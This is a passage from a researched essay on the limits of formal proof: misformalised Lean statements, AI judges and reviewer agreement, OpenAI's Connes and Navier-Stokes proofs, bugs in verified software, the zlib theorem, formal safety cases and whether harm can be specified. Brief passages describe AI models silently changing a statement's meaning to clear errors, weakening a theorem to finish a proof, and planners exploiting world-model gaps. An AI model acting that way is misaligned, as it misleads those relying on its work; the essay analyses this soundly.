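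The audits found mistakes in 11 (22 per cent) of the 50 statements that the experts had written and reviewed. This doesn't give a detection rate for the human review, because it leaves out the mistakes the reviewers had already caught. The sample was also easier than average. The team rated the statements of 207 papers by how hard they would be to formalise, and 36 of the 50 they chose were at the easiest of five levels. They attempted none of the 74 at the two hardest levels.

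In 7 other cases, the audits showed that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption it needed. One theorem, for example, bounds a quantity by a multiple of the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2, and a literal translation that left this out would have been false. Browning and colleagues added such assumptions to match what the authors presumably meant, and asked the authors when this was unclear. They also found that experts in some fields leave conventions unstated, such as which definition of a solution to an equation they are using.

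Nobody has found another mistake in the 50 statements since their release. By October 2026 people had proved 40 of them in Lean, so at least those 40 aren't false. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, contained 3,604 statements by then, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, but it isn't an error rate, because some statements may have needed several fixes and others may contain unnoticed mistakes.

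Proof attempts and reviewers can each catch errors in a formal statement that the other misses. In Wang, Yuan and colleagues' *AuxSpec* (2026), AI models wrote Lean specifications for 3,037 programming exercises. Each specification describes a correct answer twice, once in ordinary logical terms and once in a form a computer can run on test cases. All the specifications had passed tests and satisfied AI judges. When Wang and colleagues tried to prove the two descriptions always agreed, they found errors in 31 exercises, about 1 per cent. Most were in the logical description, which the tests never ran.

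Experts also compared 300 of the exercises with the original English and found errors in 21, or 7 per cent. In 9 cases, both descriptions contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that they agreed could not have exposed it. But the experts missed one error, which Wang and colleagues found only when they tried to prove that the programs met their specifications.

### Do reviewers agree with one another?

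Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. One of them, an agent based on GPT-5.2, produced 198 statements that Lean accepted as well formed. AI judges rejected 67 of these, and three people then reviewed those 67 without seeing the judges' verdicts. By majority, they found 54 unfaithful to the textbook, so at least 27 per cent of the statements that Lean accepted did not say what was meant.

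When GPT-5.2 was given Lean's error messages, it wrote more statements that the AI judges approved, but also more that Lean accepted and the judges rejected. Without any tools, it produced 54 statements that Lean accepted, of which the judges approved 45 and rejected 9. With error messages, it produced 203, of which the judges approved 127 and rejected 76. A model that keeps editing a statement until the errors disappear may change the statement's meaning.

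Reviewers disagreed about the Lean translation of one exercise. The exercise is to show that if a nonempty set of matrices contains all products and inverses of its members, it also contains the identity matrix. It takes for granted that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but the Lean translation doesn't require this. When a matrix has no inverse, Mathlib defines its "inverse" as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity matrix, so the Lean statement is false. The three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 for faithfulness, and the two AI judges gave it 6 and 10.

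On 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other 69.6 to 74.6 per cent of the time. But two people who reject nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two reviewers each reject 80 per cent of translations at random. They will both reject the same 64 per cent and both accept the same 4 per cent, so they will agree on 68 per cent. If two real reviewers with the same rejection rates agree on 72 per cent, their agreement is 4 points above chance out of a possible 32, which gives a kappa of 0.125. The pairs in Zhang and colleagues' study had kappas from 0.12 to 0.27.

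These 69 translations weren't typical. GPT-5.2's rejections had filtered out most of the clearly faithful ones, and the human majority judged 57 of the 69 unfaithful, which makes chance agreement high and kappa low. On 59 translations that another system made of randomly chosen statements, pairs of reviewers agreed 75.9 to 91.1 per cent of the time. Still, a second opinion would be most useful on the disputed translations, and reviewers were inconsistent on those. A majority vote didn't always fix this. Among the 69, Lean confirmed errors in two translations that the majority had called faithful, one of which had dropped the assumption that *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement was false.

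### The definitions behind OpenAI's August results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science with Lean proofs. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much of the code people would have to read to know what it proved. The statements, which OpenAI had put in separate files, took up 55.6 kilobytes, 1/379 of the proofs' 20.6 megabytes.

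But the statement files also contained 218 definitions of their own, supporting 38 theorems. The statement about Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups, had 223 lines and defined 22 terms. Another file had its own definitions of Turing machines (idealised computers) and NP (a standard class of computational problems). A reader has to compare each definition with the usual one, which requires knowing both Lean and the field. OpenAI described the code in its records as "agent-reviewed", which doesn't indicate that a human expert had checked the statements.

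Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist. It isn't clear how much this would have helped, because their count doesn't separate terms that Mathlib already defined from terms it lacked. They also list six ways a formal statement can fail to match the intended claim.

| Type of mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| The quantifiers are in the wrong order | In the formal Kepler conjecture, a constant can depend on the arrangement of balls |
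| A related statement replaces the original | The same proof counts balls in a finite container instead of defining density as a limit |
| A local definition replaces a standard one | OpenAI's 218 definitions |
| The statement covers too few cases | A definition in the Connes statement considers only spaces of limited size |
| The proof shows that an object meets a condition, but its argument may not apply to that object | Critics of the Connes proof made this complaint |
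| A claim about computation depends on how the author represents computers | OpenAI's own Turing machines |

The exact value of Kepler's limit of about 74 per cent is π/√18. For balls of radius 1, the formal version of his conjecture is roughly:

For every arrangement V there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, at most π*r*³/√18 + *cr*² balls have their centres within distance *r* of the origin.

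According to Kallel and El Louadi, Scharf noticed in 2017 that the proof allows a different *c* for each arrangement, although the intended claim is that a single *c* works for all of them. The same difference exists between "every bridge has had an inspector" and "one inspector has visited every bridge".

But the weaker version is enough for Kepler's conjecture. Dividing by *r*³ turns the left side into the share of space that the balls fill, apart from effects at the edge of the container, and the right side into π/√18 + *c*/*r*. As *r* grows, *c*/*r* approaches zero whatever *c* is, so no arrangement has a density above π/√18. A single *c* for every arrangement would also show how quickly the edge effects disappear. Hales (2022), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, reports an informal calculation that *c* = 24,373 works. He and his colleagues had deliberately kept volumes out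 of the statement to make it simpler. This made it easier to read, but readers have to work out how it relates to density.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group. Alain Connes conjectured that different groups always give different algebras if the groups are ICC and have a form of rigidity called property (T). A group is ICC if it is infinite and every element *g*, except the identity, has infinitely many conjugates, which are elements of the form *hgh*⁻¹. OpenAI's August proof constructs different groups with both properties that have the same algebra.

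Within a day, a critique argued that OpenAI's groups were not ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI rejected it, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique also seemed to be machine-written and to come from an institution that existed only as a website. Four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Kallel and El Louadi described the dispute as unresolved. They took no side on the mathematics, but complained that no specialist appeared to have read the 223 lines and publicly explained what they meant.

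Kallel and El Louadi report that the Lean statement explicitly requires the groups to be ICC and defines this in the standard way, which largely answers their own critique. If their description is right, the kernel has checked that the groups are ICC, and nobody has to follow the construction to confirm it. They treat it as an open question whether OpenAI's lemmas about ICC groups apply to the groups in the proof, but the kernel checks this too. Their critique could be right only if both the kernel and a second kernel had accepted a bad proof.

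Other definitions in the statement could still be wrong. Kallel and El Louadi point out that its definition of property (T) considers only spaces up to a certain size. The restriction makes no difference here because the groups are countable. If a countable group fails the test for property (T) on a large space, it also fails on a small part of that space, which the definition covers. But a reader needs some knowledge of the subject to see this, and would have to check the remaining definitions in the same way.

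There is no longer any doubt that the conjecture is false. Shuoxing Zhou had drafted another counterexample by 27 July, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou's paper, *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026), describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T) and explains that both constructions rely on the same principle. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal mathematics, lists a conditional Lean version of Zhou's result, which assumes some results without proving them. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives a third counterexample. The proof that its groups are ICC takes only about half a page, so a specialist could check this part without knowing Lean. Weisstein's entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, credits OpenAI with the disproof.

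All of these works contradict the August critique's suggestion that the conjecture might have survived, though none answers the critique point by point. Zhou and Weisstein both accept that OpenAI's groups are ICC. Zhou also thanks several specialists for comments, including Cyril Houdayer, who had earlier proposed a narrower version of the conjecture, but they were commenting on an ordinary paper, not on OpenAI's Lean statement.

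### A correct theorem with a different proof

Even when a Lean proof establishes the right theorem, the written proof published with it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of the correct (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that the proof had "passed Lean" might think the written version was correct.

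They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" in a finite time. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function by using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest lemma in the Lean code is weaker because it needs the first *m* + 5 derivatives to reach the same kind of conclusion. The paper and the Lean code also use different arguments to bound the effect of pressure, and they reach different bounds.

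The formal theorem would stand even if the paper's lemma turned out to be false, because the kernel checked that the lemmas in the Lean code, weaker or not, lead to the final statement. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper contains an error, but they argue that it still needs ordinary refereeing. That refereeing matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives, since Lean has confirmed only the version with *m* + 5, but not to someone who only needs to know whether solutions can blow up.

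*Unit* (2026) responds to this problem with a program that helps people compare a formal proof with a detailed written one. The program shows where the formal proof applies lemmas and unpacks definitions, so a reader can look for the same steps in the written one. It doesn't check whether the two proofs match.

### Finding the definitions that matter

Yanahama and Sannai's program Lean Compass works out which parts of a Lean project a person has to read. It starts from a theorem's statement and collects the definitions the statement uses, then the definitions those use, and so on. It skips anything that appears only in proofs, because Lean's kernel checks proofs. For one theorem about Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement, this reduced the number of theorems and definitions to read from 227 to 14.

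In three projects that consisted mostly of proofs, Lean Compass removed 94 to 99 per cent of the items on average, but it removed only 27 per cent in a cryptography project with many interlocking definitions. These percentages are of items, not reading time, and one difficult definition may take longer to check than ten easy ones. Lean Compass also assumes that all of Mathlib's definitions are right.

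This assumption is fairly safe, since many people have read and used those definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had a definition of it. But Browning and colleagues found that Mathlib often can't yet express theorems in several large fields, including symplectic geometry and Lie theory. Readers also have to know Mathlib's conventions, such as including 0 in ℕ and giving every matrix an "inverse".

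The people who understand a theorem best may be unable to read its Lean version. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library meant to let researchers in economics and computation formalise their papers without learning Lean. AI models write the code and put each paper's definitions and theorems in one short file, separate from proofs that can exceed 100,000 lines. Researchers can record on a dashboard whether each translation is right. Garg writes that errors are most common in translation, and that checking it ultimately depends on contributors who know Lean.

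### Examples, back-translation and AI judges

Trying examples takes less skill than reading formulas. People in the experiments on temporal logic judged single examples much better than they wrote formulas. Anyone who tried *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 would see that Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Readers can test more abstract definitions with small theorems. For a definition of ICC, they can ask for a proof that some well-known ICC group satisfies it and that a finite group doesn't. Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors to test special cases and to look for surprisingly easy proofs or disproofs, which would suggest a mistake. Tests can still miss errors, as they did in 31 of Wang and colleagues' exercises.

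A program can also translate a Lean statement back into English for people who don't know Lean. Bastounis and colleagues object that this second translation may be unfaithful too. Even an accurate translation may not reveal an error in the Lean statement. Buzzard's false statement becomes "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not equal to *c*ⁿ", which looks right to anyone who thinks the natural numbers start at 1.

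AI judges can compare the English and the Lean directly. On the 59 translations of randomly chosen statements, Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation if it was well formed and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved it. These verdicts matched the human majority on 91.5 per cent of the translations, and people confirmed 44 of the 46 that passed. Gemini added little, since across all the systems it approved 98.7 per cent of what GPT-5.2 had approved. Zhang and colleagues warn that different AI models tend to make the same errors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

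An AI judge's rejections also become less useful as translations improve. Suppose a judge rejects 90 per cent of unfaithful statements and, wrongly, 10 per cent of faithful ones. If 300 out of 1,000 statements are unfaithful, it will reject 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so 79 per cent of its rejections will be justified. If only 10 are unfaithful, it will reject 9 of those and 99 faithful ones, so only 8 per cent will be justified.

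Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 translations, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 4 as translation errors. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, so that count may be too low. But Lean also proved nine pairs of statements equivalent, though GPT-5.2 had graded the two statements in each pair differently.

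Newer models seem more useful as auditors than GPT-5.2 was as a judge. In AnnalsChallenge, they found mistakes that experienced people had missed, and people checked each finding before changing a statement. This procedure protects against false alarms, but not against errors that both the models and the people miss.

### Could a machine settle the question?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can settle, even in principle, whether a formal statement is faithful to the informal question behind it. They reason that a machine could compare a Lean statement with the question only after the question had been written in a formal language, and that this new version would then need the same check. In their view, the process can end only when a person judges that some formal statement means what people intended.

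The argument shows that no derivation can prove a formal statement faithful to an informal claim, because a derivation can only relate formal statements to one another. But it doesn't show that a machine can't judge faithfulness. An AI model can read the English and the Lean, as a person does, and judge whether they match without needing a formal version of the English. Its judgement may be wrong, but human reviewers can't prove theirs either, and AnnalsChallenge shows that a model can sometimes correct them.

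Bastounis and colleagues make a different argument, based on the theory of computation. They show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. One reason resolving ambiguities is even harder is that whether a phrase refers to anything can depend on a difficult mathematical question. For instance, "the smallest counterexample to the conjecture" refers to a number only if the conjecture is false.

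This result rules out a program that resolves every ambiguity in every text. A program may still be able to interpret ordinary theorems, just as programmers can prove that particular programs finish even though the halting problem has no general solution. We have no reason to think people could resolve every ambiguity either. A person or program that gets stuck can say so and ask the author, as Browning and colleagues did when they couldn't tell what a theorem was supposed to mean.

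## Does the method work for arguments about the world?

When a mathematical term is unclear, people can usually look up its definition or ask the author, but "safe", "harmful" and "perfect" have no agreed definitions. Arguments about the world also have premises that could be false, such as that a sensor works or that engineers have found every hazard. People have still tried to formalise arguments about God, aircraft, computer networks and AI systems, with mixed results.

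### Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists from definitions and logic alone. The logician Kurt Gödel wrote one in 1970 using modal logic, which adds operators for "necessarily" and "possibly" to ordinary logic. His argument is about "positive" properties, a term that its axioms leave undefined. The main premises are roughly:

1. For every property, either it or its opposite is positive, but not both.
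2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. A being is God-like if it has every positive property, and being God-like is itself positive.
4. Necessary existence is positive.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that any positive property could belong to something. Nothing could be a round square, for example, so being a round square necessarily implies every property, including not being a round square. In the same way, any claim about every bridge in a county is true if the county has no bridges. If being a round square were positive, then by premise 2 not being one would be positive too, which premise 1 rules out.

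A God-like being is therefore possible, and by premise 4 it would exist necessarily. In the modal logic behind the argument, whatever is possibly necessary is true, so a God-like being exists.

Gödel's manuscript began to circulate in the early 1970s. *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, by Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, reports that nobody noticed the manuscript's axioms contradict one another until 2013, when a program called Leo-II discovered this automatically.

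The mistake is in Gödel's definition of an essence, which he used to define necessary existence. A property is an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has, and a thing exists necessarily if something must have each of its essences. But Gödel didn't require a thing to have its own essences. Nothing can be a round square, so being one necessarily implies every property, and by his definition it is an essence of everything. A thing could then exist necessarily only if something had to be a round square, so nothing can exist necessarily. This contradicts premise 4, which makes necessary existence positive and therefore a property something could have.

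*Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) reports that Leo-II used an empty property in this way. The logician Dana Scott had already removed the problem when he transcribed the manuscript, by slightly changing the definition so that a thing must have its own essences.

Leo-II's discovery that the axioms contradict each other is good evidence for formalising arguments. Any statement follows from contradictory axioms, including that God doesn't exist, so the original argument supported nothing. Timothy Chow called the flaw "a minor, fixable bug" in a mailing-list discussion, and Benzmüller replied in *Odifreddi* (2022) that, as far as he knew, nobody had found it before Leo-II. Both can be right, since one extra condition fixes the problem. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo still had to spend a long time understanding and verifying the program's refutation.

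Formalising an argument can also show what else its premises imply. *Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* reports that in 2014 the same two researchers used theorem provers and proof assistants to verify Scott's version. But Benzmüller notes that this version implies "modal collapse", which means that everything true is necessarily true. Anyone who thinks some things could have happened differently therefore has a reason to reject at least one premise. Later versions by other philosophers avoid modal collapse.

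A valid derivation doesn't show that its premises are true. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) uses Lean's `axiom` command to introduce both the undefined symbol "positive" and Gödel's premises. Unlike Lean's three standard axioms, these premises are what believers and sceptics disagree about. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller leaves it to theologians and philosophers to investigate the simplified versions of the argument that computers have helped to find.

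### Formal safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in some industries require one. A safety case for a bridge controller might include the claim that engineers have identified and dealt with every hazard, with tests and inspections as evidence.

In *On the Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby (2015) proposes that people first judge the evidence. They accept claims that are credible enough as premises, and deductive logic connects these premises to the conclusion. A program can check the logic, which leaves experts more time for the evidence. Evaluators could also remove an assumption and see whether the proof still works.

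The threshold for accepting a premise matters because a proof checker treats every accepted premise as certain. If a conclusion depends on ten independent premises, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent.

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Graydon reviewed 20 papers that proposed formalising safety cases or similar arguments. None had substantial evidence that formalising them helped, or even that it would solve a problem in real safety cases. Only Rushby acknowledged that the benefits were a hypothesis that still needed testing.

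One of the papers did cite evidence that safety cases often contain fallacies, from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues. Two reviewers read three real safety cases and found 45 fallacies. The cases were for flying aircraft closer together vertically, storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing European air traffic as a whole. Graydon points out that none of the kinds of fallacy the reviewers found is strictly formal, meaning detectable from the argument's form alone.

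| Kind of fallacy | Number found | Why a proof checker could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The author can add a false rule that links the reasons to the claim |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 10 | The checker doesn't know what the symbols stand for |
| Irrelevant premises | 5 | The author can add a rule that makes them count |
| Leaving out key evidence | 5 | The checker doesn't know what evidence the claim needs |
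| Generalising too hastily | 4 | The checker can't tell whether a list of cases is complete |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The conclusion may follow from a false rule |
| Assuming that safe parts make a safe whole | 2 | The checker doesn't know how the parts interact |

Graydon illustrates the problem of ambiguous words with a business called Desert Bank. A program given the premises that banks are next to rivers and that Desert Bank is a bank concludes that Desert Bank is next to a river. A human reader sees at once that "bank" has two meanings.

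Formalising might still expose some of these fallacies indirectly. In the aircraft case, the claim was that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of the four premises supporting it were only that somebody had specified parts of the training. A formal version would need a rule such as "if somebody has specified the training, its design is valid". A program would accept this rule, but a reviewer might find it harder to overlook once it was written down. The benefit would come from writing out the missing premise, which people can also do in English.

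Human review wasn't reliable either. The two reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies. This understates their agreement, because one of them stopped marking a mistake that the aircraft case repeated many times. But each reviewer found two examples of misleading language in that case that the other didn't flag. These disagreements support Rushby's view that reviewers need help, although a proof checker wouldn't help much with the fallacies they disagreed about.

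Three safety cases are also a small sample, and two of them were preliminary, so formal fallacies may be more common elsewhere. Graydon notes that nobody knew how often reviewers of safety cases miss these fallacies, but the experiments on conditionals suggest that reviewers would miss some.

He proposed asking one group of volunteers to look only for informal fallacies and another to look for both formal and informal ones, then comparing how long the groups took and counting the formal fallacies the second group missed. He also wanted to test whether managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors understand a formal version of an argument as well as an informal one. If they don't, formalising could make a system less safe, because people use safety cases to decide how to operate and change it. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues,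 2016) proposes using software to help find fallacies because manual reviews need expensive experts. But a program would have to interpret an argument's meaning to detect most of the fallacies in the table, and it could misinterpret the argument just as people do.

### Bugs in verified software

Unlike a safety case, a program is already written in a formal language, so engineers can prove that it meets a specification without first translating it from English. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems whose developers had written such proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers and coordinates them with protocols that are hard to implement correctly.

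Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in formally verified systems. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. None were in the protocols, although the researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Similar systems without proofs had many protocol bugs.

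Many of the bugs came from false assumptions about real computers. One system, Verdi, regularly saved a snapshot of its data to disk, but erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one. If the computer crashed in between, the data was lost. Another, Chapar, relied on the network never delivering the same message twice. The network could deliver duplicates, and an old update could then overwrite a newer one.

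The specification of the third system, IronFleet, didn't require it to ignore duplicate requests. If a request to withdraw £100 arrived twice, a program that met the specification could withdraw £200. IronFleet's code did ignore duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug because people who build applications on such a system generally expect the protection.

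Breaking a program on purpose is a useful way to test its specification. If the proof still succeeds after someone removes a feature, the specification doesn't require that feature, and a person can learn this without understanding every formula. Fonseca and colleagues' testing tools, which included this technique, detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

The three systems were research prototypes, so these numbers don't show how many bugs a commercial system would have. Most of the bugs were in the code around the verified part, which was often only a few hundred lines long. This suggests that proof checking works well on the code it covers but doesn't protect the whole system.

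### What the zlib theorem leaves out

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean. De Moura (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the new version passed zlib's existing tests and that Claude proved theorems about it with minimal human guidance. The main theorem is short enough to read in full.

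| Part of the theorem | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(data : ByteArray)` | Take any sequence of bytes |
| `(level : UInt8)` | and any compression level from 0 to 255. |
| `(hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024)` | If the data is smaller than about 1.07 billion bytes, |
| `ZlibDecode.decompressSingle (ZlibEncode.compress data level)` | then compressing it and decompressing the result |
| `= .ok data` | succeeds and gives back the original data. |

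In a March talk, de Moura said the code was proved correct "for every possible input", but the third line excludes large files. He explains elsewhere that Claude chose the limit because it was enough to complete the proof. By June, a version on Lean's website had replaced that limit with a maximum output size that the user can set.

The theorem also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. *file/zip file sizes*, a discussion among programmers, describes a real compressor with a bug that stopped it from compressing properly, or perhaps at all. Decompression still returned the right data, so testing whether it restored the original wouldn't have revealed the bug.

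The theorem also doesn't require the functions to use the zlib format. If both implemented the format wrongly in the same way, they could work together but fail to read files made by other programs. The existing tests help to rule this out, but someone who read only the theorem wouldn't know that. The theorem also doesn't cover how the program handles damaged or malicious files, or how much time and memory it needs.

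kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes a search for faults in a larger package that includes this code. Claude tested it with more than 105 million inputs, many of them malformed, without access to the theorems. It found no memory errors in the package's Lean code, which is impressive because such errors have troubled ordinary compression software for decades.

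It found two bugs outside the part that the proofs cover. One was in the package's archive reader, which had no theorems and used the size written in a file without checking it. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could make the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes of memory. If *n* was the largest number the computer could represent, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and the program could write far more data than they could hold. The theorem about compression was still true, because it describes the functions mathematically and not the memory they use when they run.

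Reading clause by clause is just as useful for other verified programs. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder for a newer compression format, Zstandard. AI models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of a table the decoder builds, including that the table has the right size. But the theorem applies only if the function that builds the table produces one, so a function that always failed would satisfy it. The programmer also tested the function on three examples from the format's official description, and such a function would not pass those tests.

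### Can anyone specify harm?

A requirement such as "the output equals the input" is easy to formalise. Tegmark and Omohundro, and Dalrymple and colleagues, want safety proofs for AI systems. These proofs would need a formal definition of harm and a world model, and critics doubt that anyone could write either in a form people could check.

Suppose an AI system decides when to close a county's bridges. A rule that no vehicle over 40 tonnes may cross North bridge is easy to write formally, but "never harm anyone" is much harder. Closing a bridge in a storm protects drivers but might delay an ambulance. Whoever writes the formal definition would have to decide whether the delay counts as harm, and how likely an injury must be before the system has to prevent it. People who disagree about these questions would disagree about the definition, and a proof could not resolve their disagreement.

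De Moura accepts that a specification for an AI safety monitor "encodes values, not just logic". He argues that writing it formally and publicly at least makes the choices explicit, so others can audit them. He adds that AI systems can explain the specification in plain language. A county council could object more easily to a written rule about ambulances than to a hidden pattern in an AI system's behaviour.

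In May 2026 de Moura said that confirming a formal statement's meaning "remains the human job". Plain language may help people do this less than he hopes, since it made no significant difference in the first capture-the-flag experiment.

Another answer is to prove narrower properties instead of trying to define harm. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation has joined Lean's developers and the makers of the messaging app Signal in a project called Signal Shot, which aims to verify Signal's protocol and code. Nobody has to define harm to require that only the intended recipient can read a message, though that requirement still involves assumptions about what attackers can do. Secure software could also make it harder for an AI system to break into other computers. Success would show that the method can handle important, complicated software, but not that anyone can specify harm. A system that obeyed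 every narrow rule could still cause harm that none of the rules covered.

### Can anyone write the world model?

The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe also depends on the world model being right. Verdi's developers were wrong about how a disk behaves during a crash, even though people design disks and document how they work. A model of drivers, weather or financial markets would leave out far more.

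A world model can cover a range of conditions instead of predicting everything exactly. Engineers could model any wind speed up to 100 kilometres an hour and prove that the bridge system is safe throughout that range. If a sensor measured a stronger wind, a monitor could close the bridges. This works when people know which quantities matter and can measure them, but a monitor won't detect a danger that nobody thought to include in the model.

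A very cautious model can also make useful proofs impossible. If it allows drivers to do anything physically possible, no bridge can be proved safe to open, because a driver could always swerve into another car. Engineers then have to exclude some behaviour as too unlikely, and someone has to judge whether they are right.

Gaps in a model of the world are more dangerous when an AI system uses the model to plan its actions. Unlike a compression library, such a system searches for actions that score well according to the model. Some actions may score well only because the model is wrong, and a more thorough search is more likely to find them.

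A strong proof can't make up for weak evidence for the model it relies on. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong. If disaster could follow whenever the model is wrong, we can conclude only that the overall chance of disaster is at most slightly over 1 per cent. Better evidence for the model could lower that figure, whereas improving the proof's bound to one in a billion would hardly change it.

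## Is a proof that nobody has read a good reason for belief?

Mathematicians disagree about what they gained when Lean accepted 17 million lines that nobody had read, even though pure mathematics has no sensors that can fail or drivers whose behavior must be predicted. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about unread proofs since the 1970s, and some of their premises have held up much better than others.

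### The social-process argument

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving that software meets its specification. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. People have good reason to believe a theorem only once others have read its proof, criticised it, simplified it and used it.
2. Nobody can do this with a machine-checked verification, because it is too long and tedious to read.
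3. So a machine-checked verification gives nobody good reason to believe what it proves.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. History gives the first premise some support. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts how Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online and never sent it to a journal. Mathematicians accepted it after several teams checked his arguments and filled them in, in long written accounts. Shinichi Mochizuki published his proof of the *abc* conjecture in a refereed journal in 2021, but other mathematicians had already reported a gap in it, and the mathematical community hasn't accepted it.

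These cases show that reading is a good way to test a proof, but not that it is the only way. Reading also fails quite often. Years after publishing one of his papers, Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, found that a key lemma in it was wrong. He concluded that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments, and he spent his last years on machine-checked mathematics. Most papers get far less attention than his did. If the first premise were true, people would have little reason to believe most published theorems.

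Defenders of proof assistants can also cite the software's record. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check one of his own theorems that he wasn't sure about, and they finished in 2022. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists other successes, including the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. But people had already worked out the arguments for most of the theorems on that list. The record shows that machine checks can confirm human reasoning, but it is weaker evidence for trusting proofs that no person has worked out.

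Fukui thinks De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would happen. People read, criticise and use Lean's kernel and Mathlib's definitions, which is how, within three days, they found the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A weaker premise might therefore be true: people have good reason to believe a theorem only if others have scrutinised either its proof or the method that checked it. The Riemann proof meets this condition.

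### DeMillo and Lipton return to the argument

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the 1979 argument to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. They call the release "industrial pollution" because producing a proof now takes almost no effort, while human attention is as scarce as ever. The mathematician Terence Tao shares part of this worry in his slides *Math 2.0* (2026). He says that solving problems was a good proxy for mathematicians' deeper goals when proofs were scarce, but that pursuing it blindly now does harm. These concerns could be valid even if all the manuscripts were correct.

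DeMillo and Lipton also raise three objections to machine-checked proofs themselves. One is that the definitions may be wrong, so a machine could prove a theorem about the wrong objects. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler believed that any solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and mathematicians needed about another century to settle which solids the formula covers.

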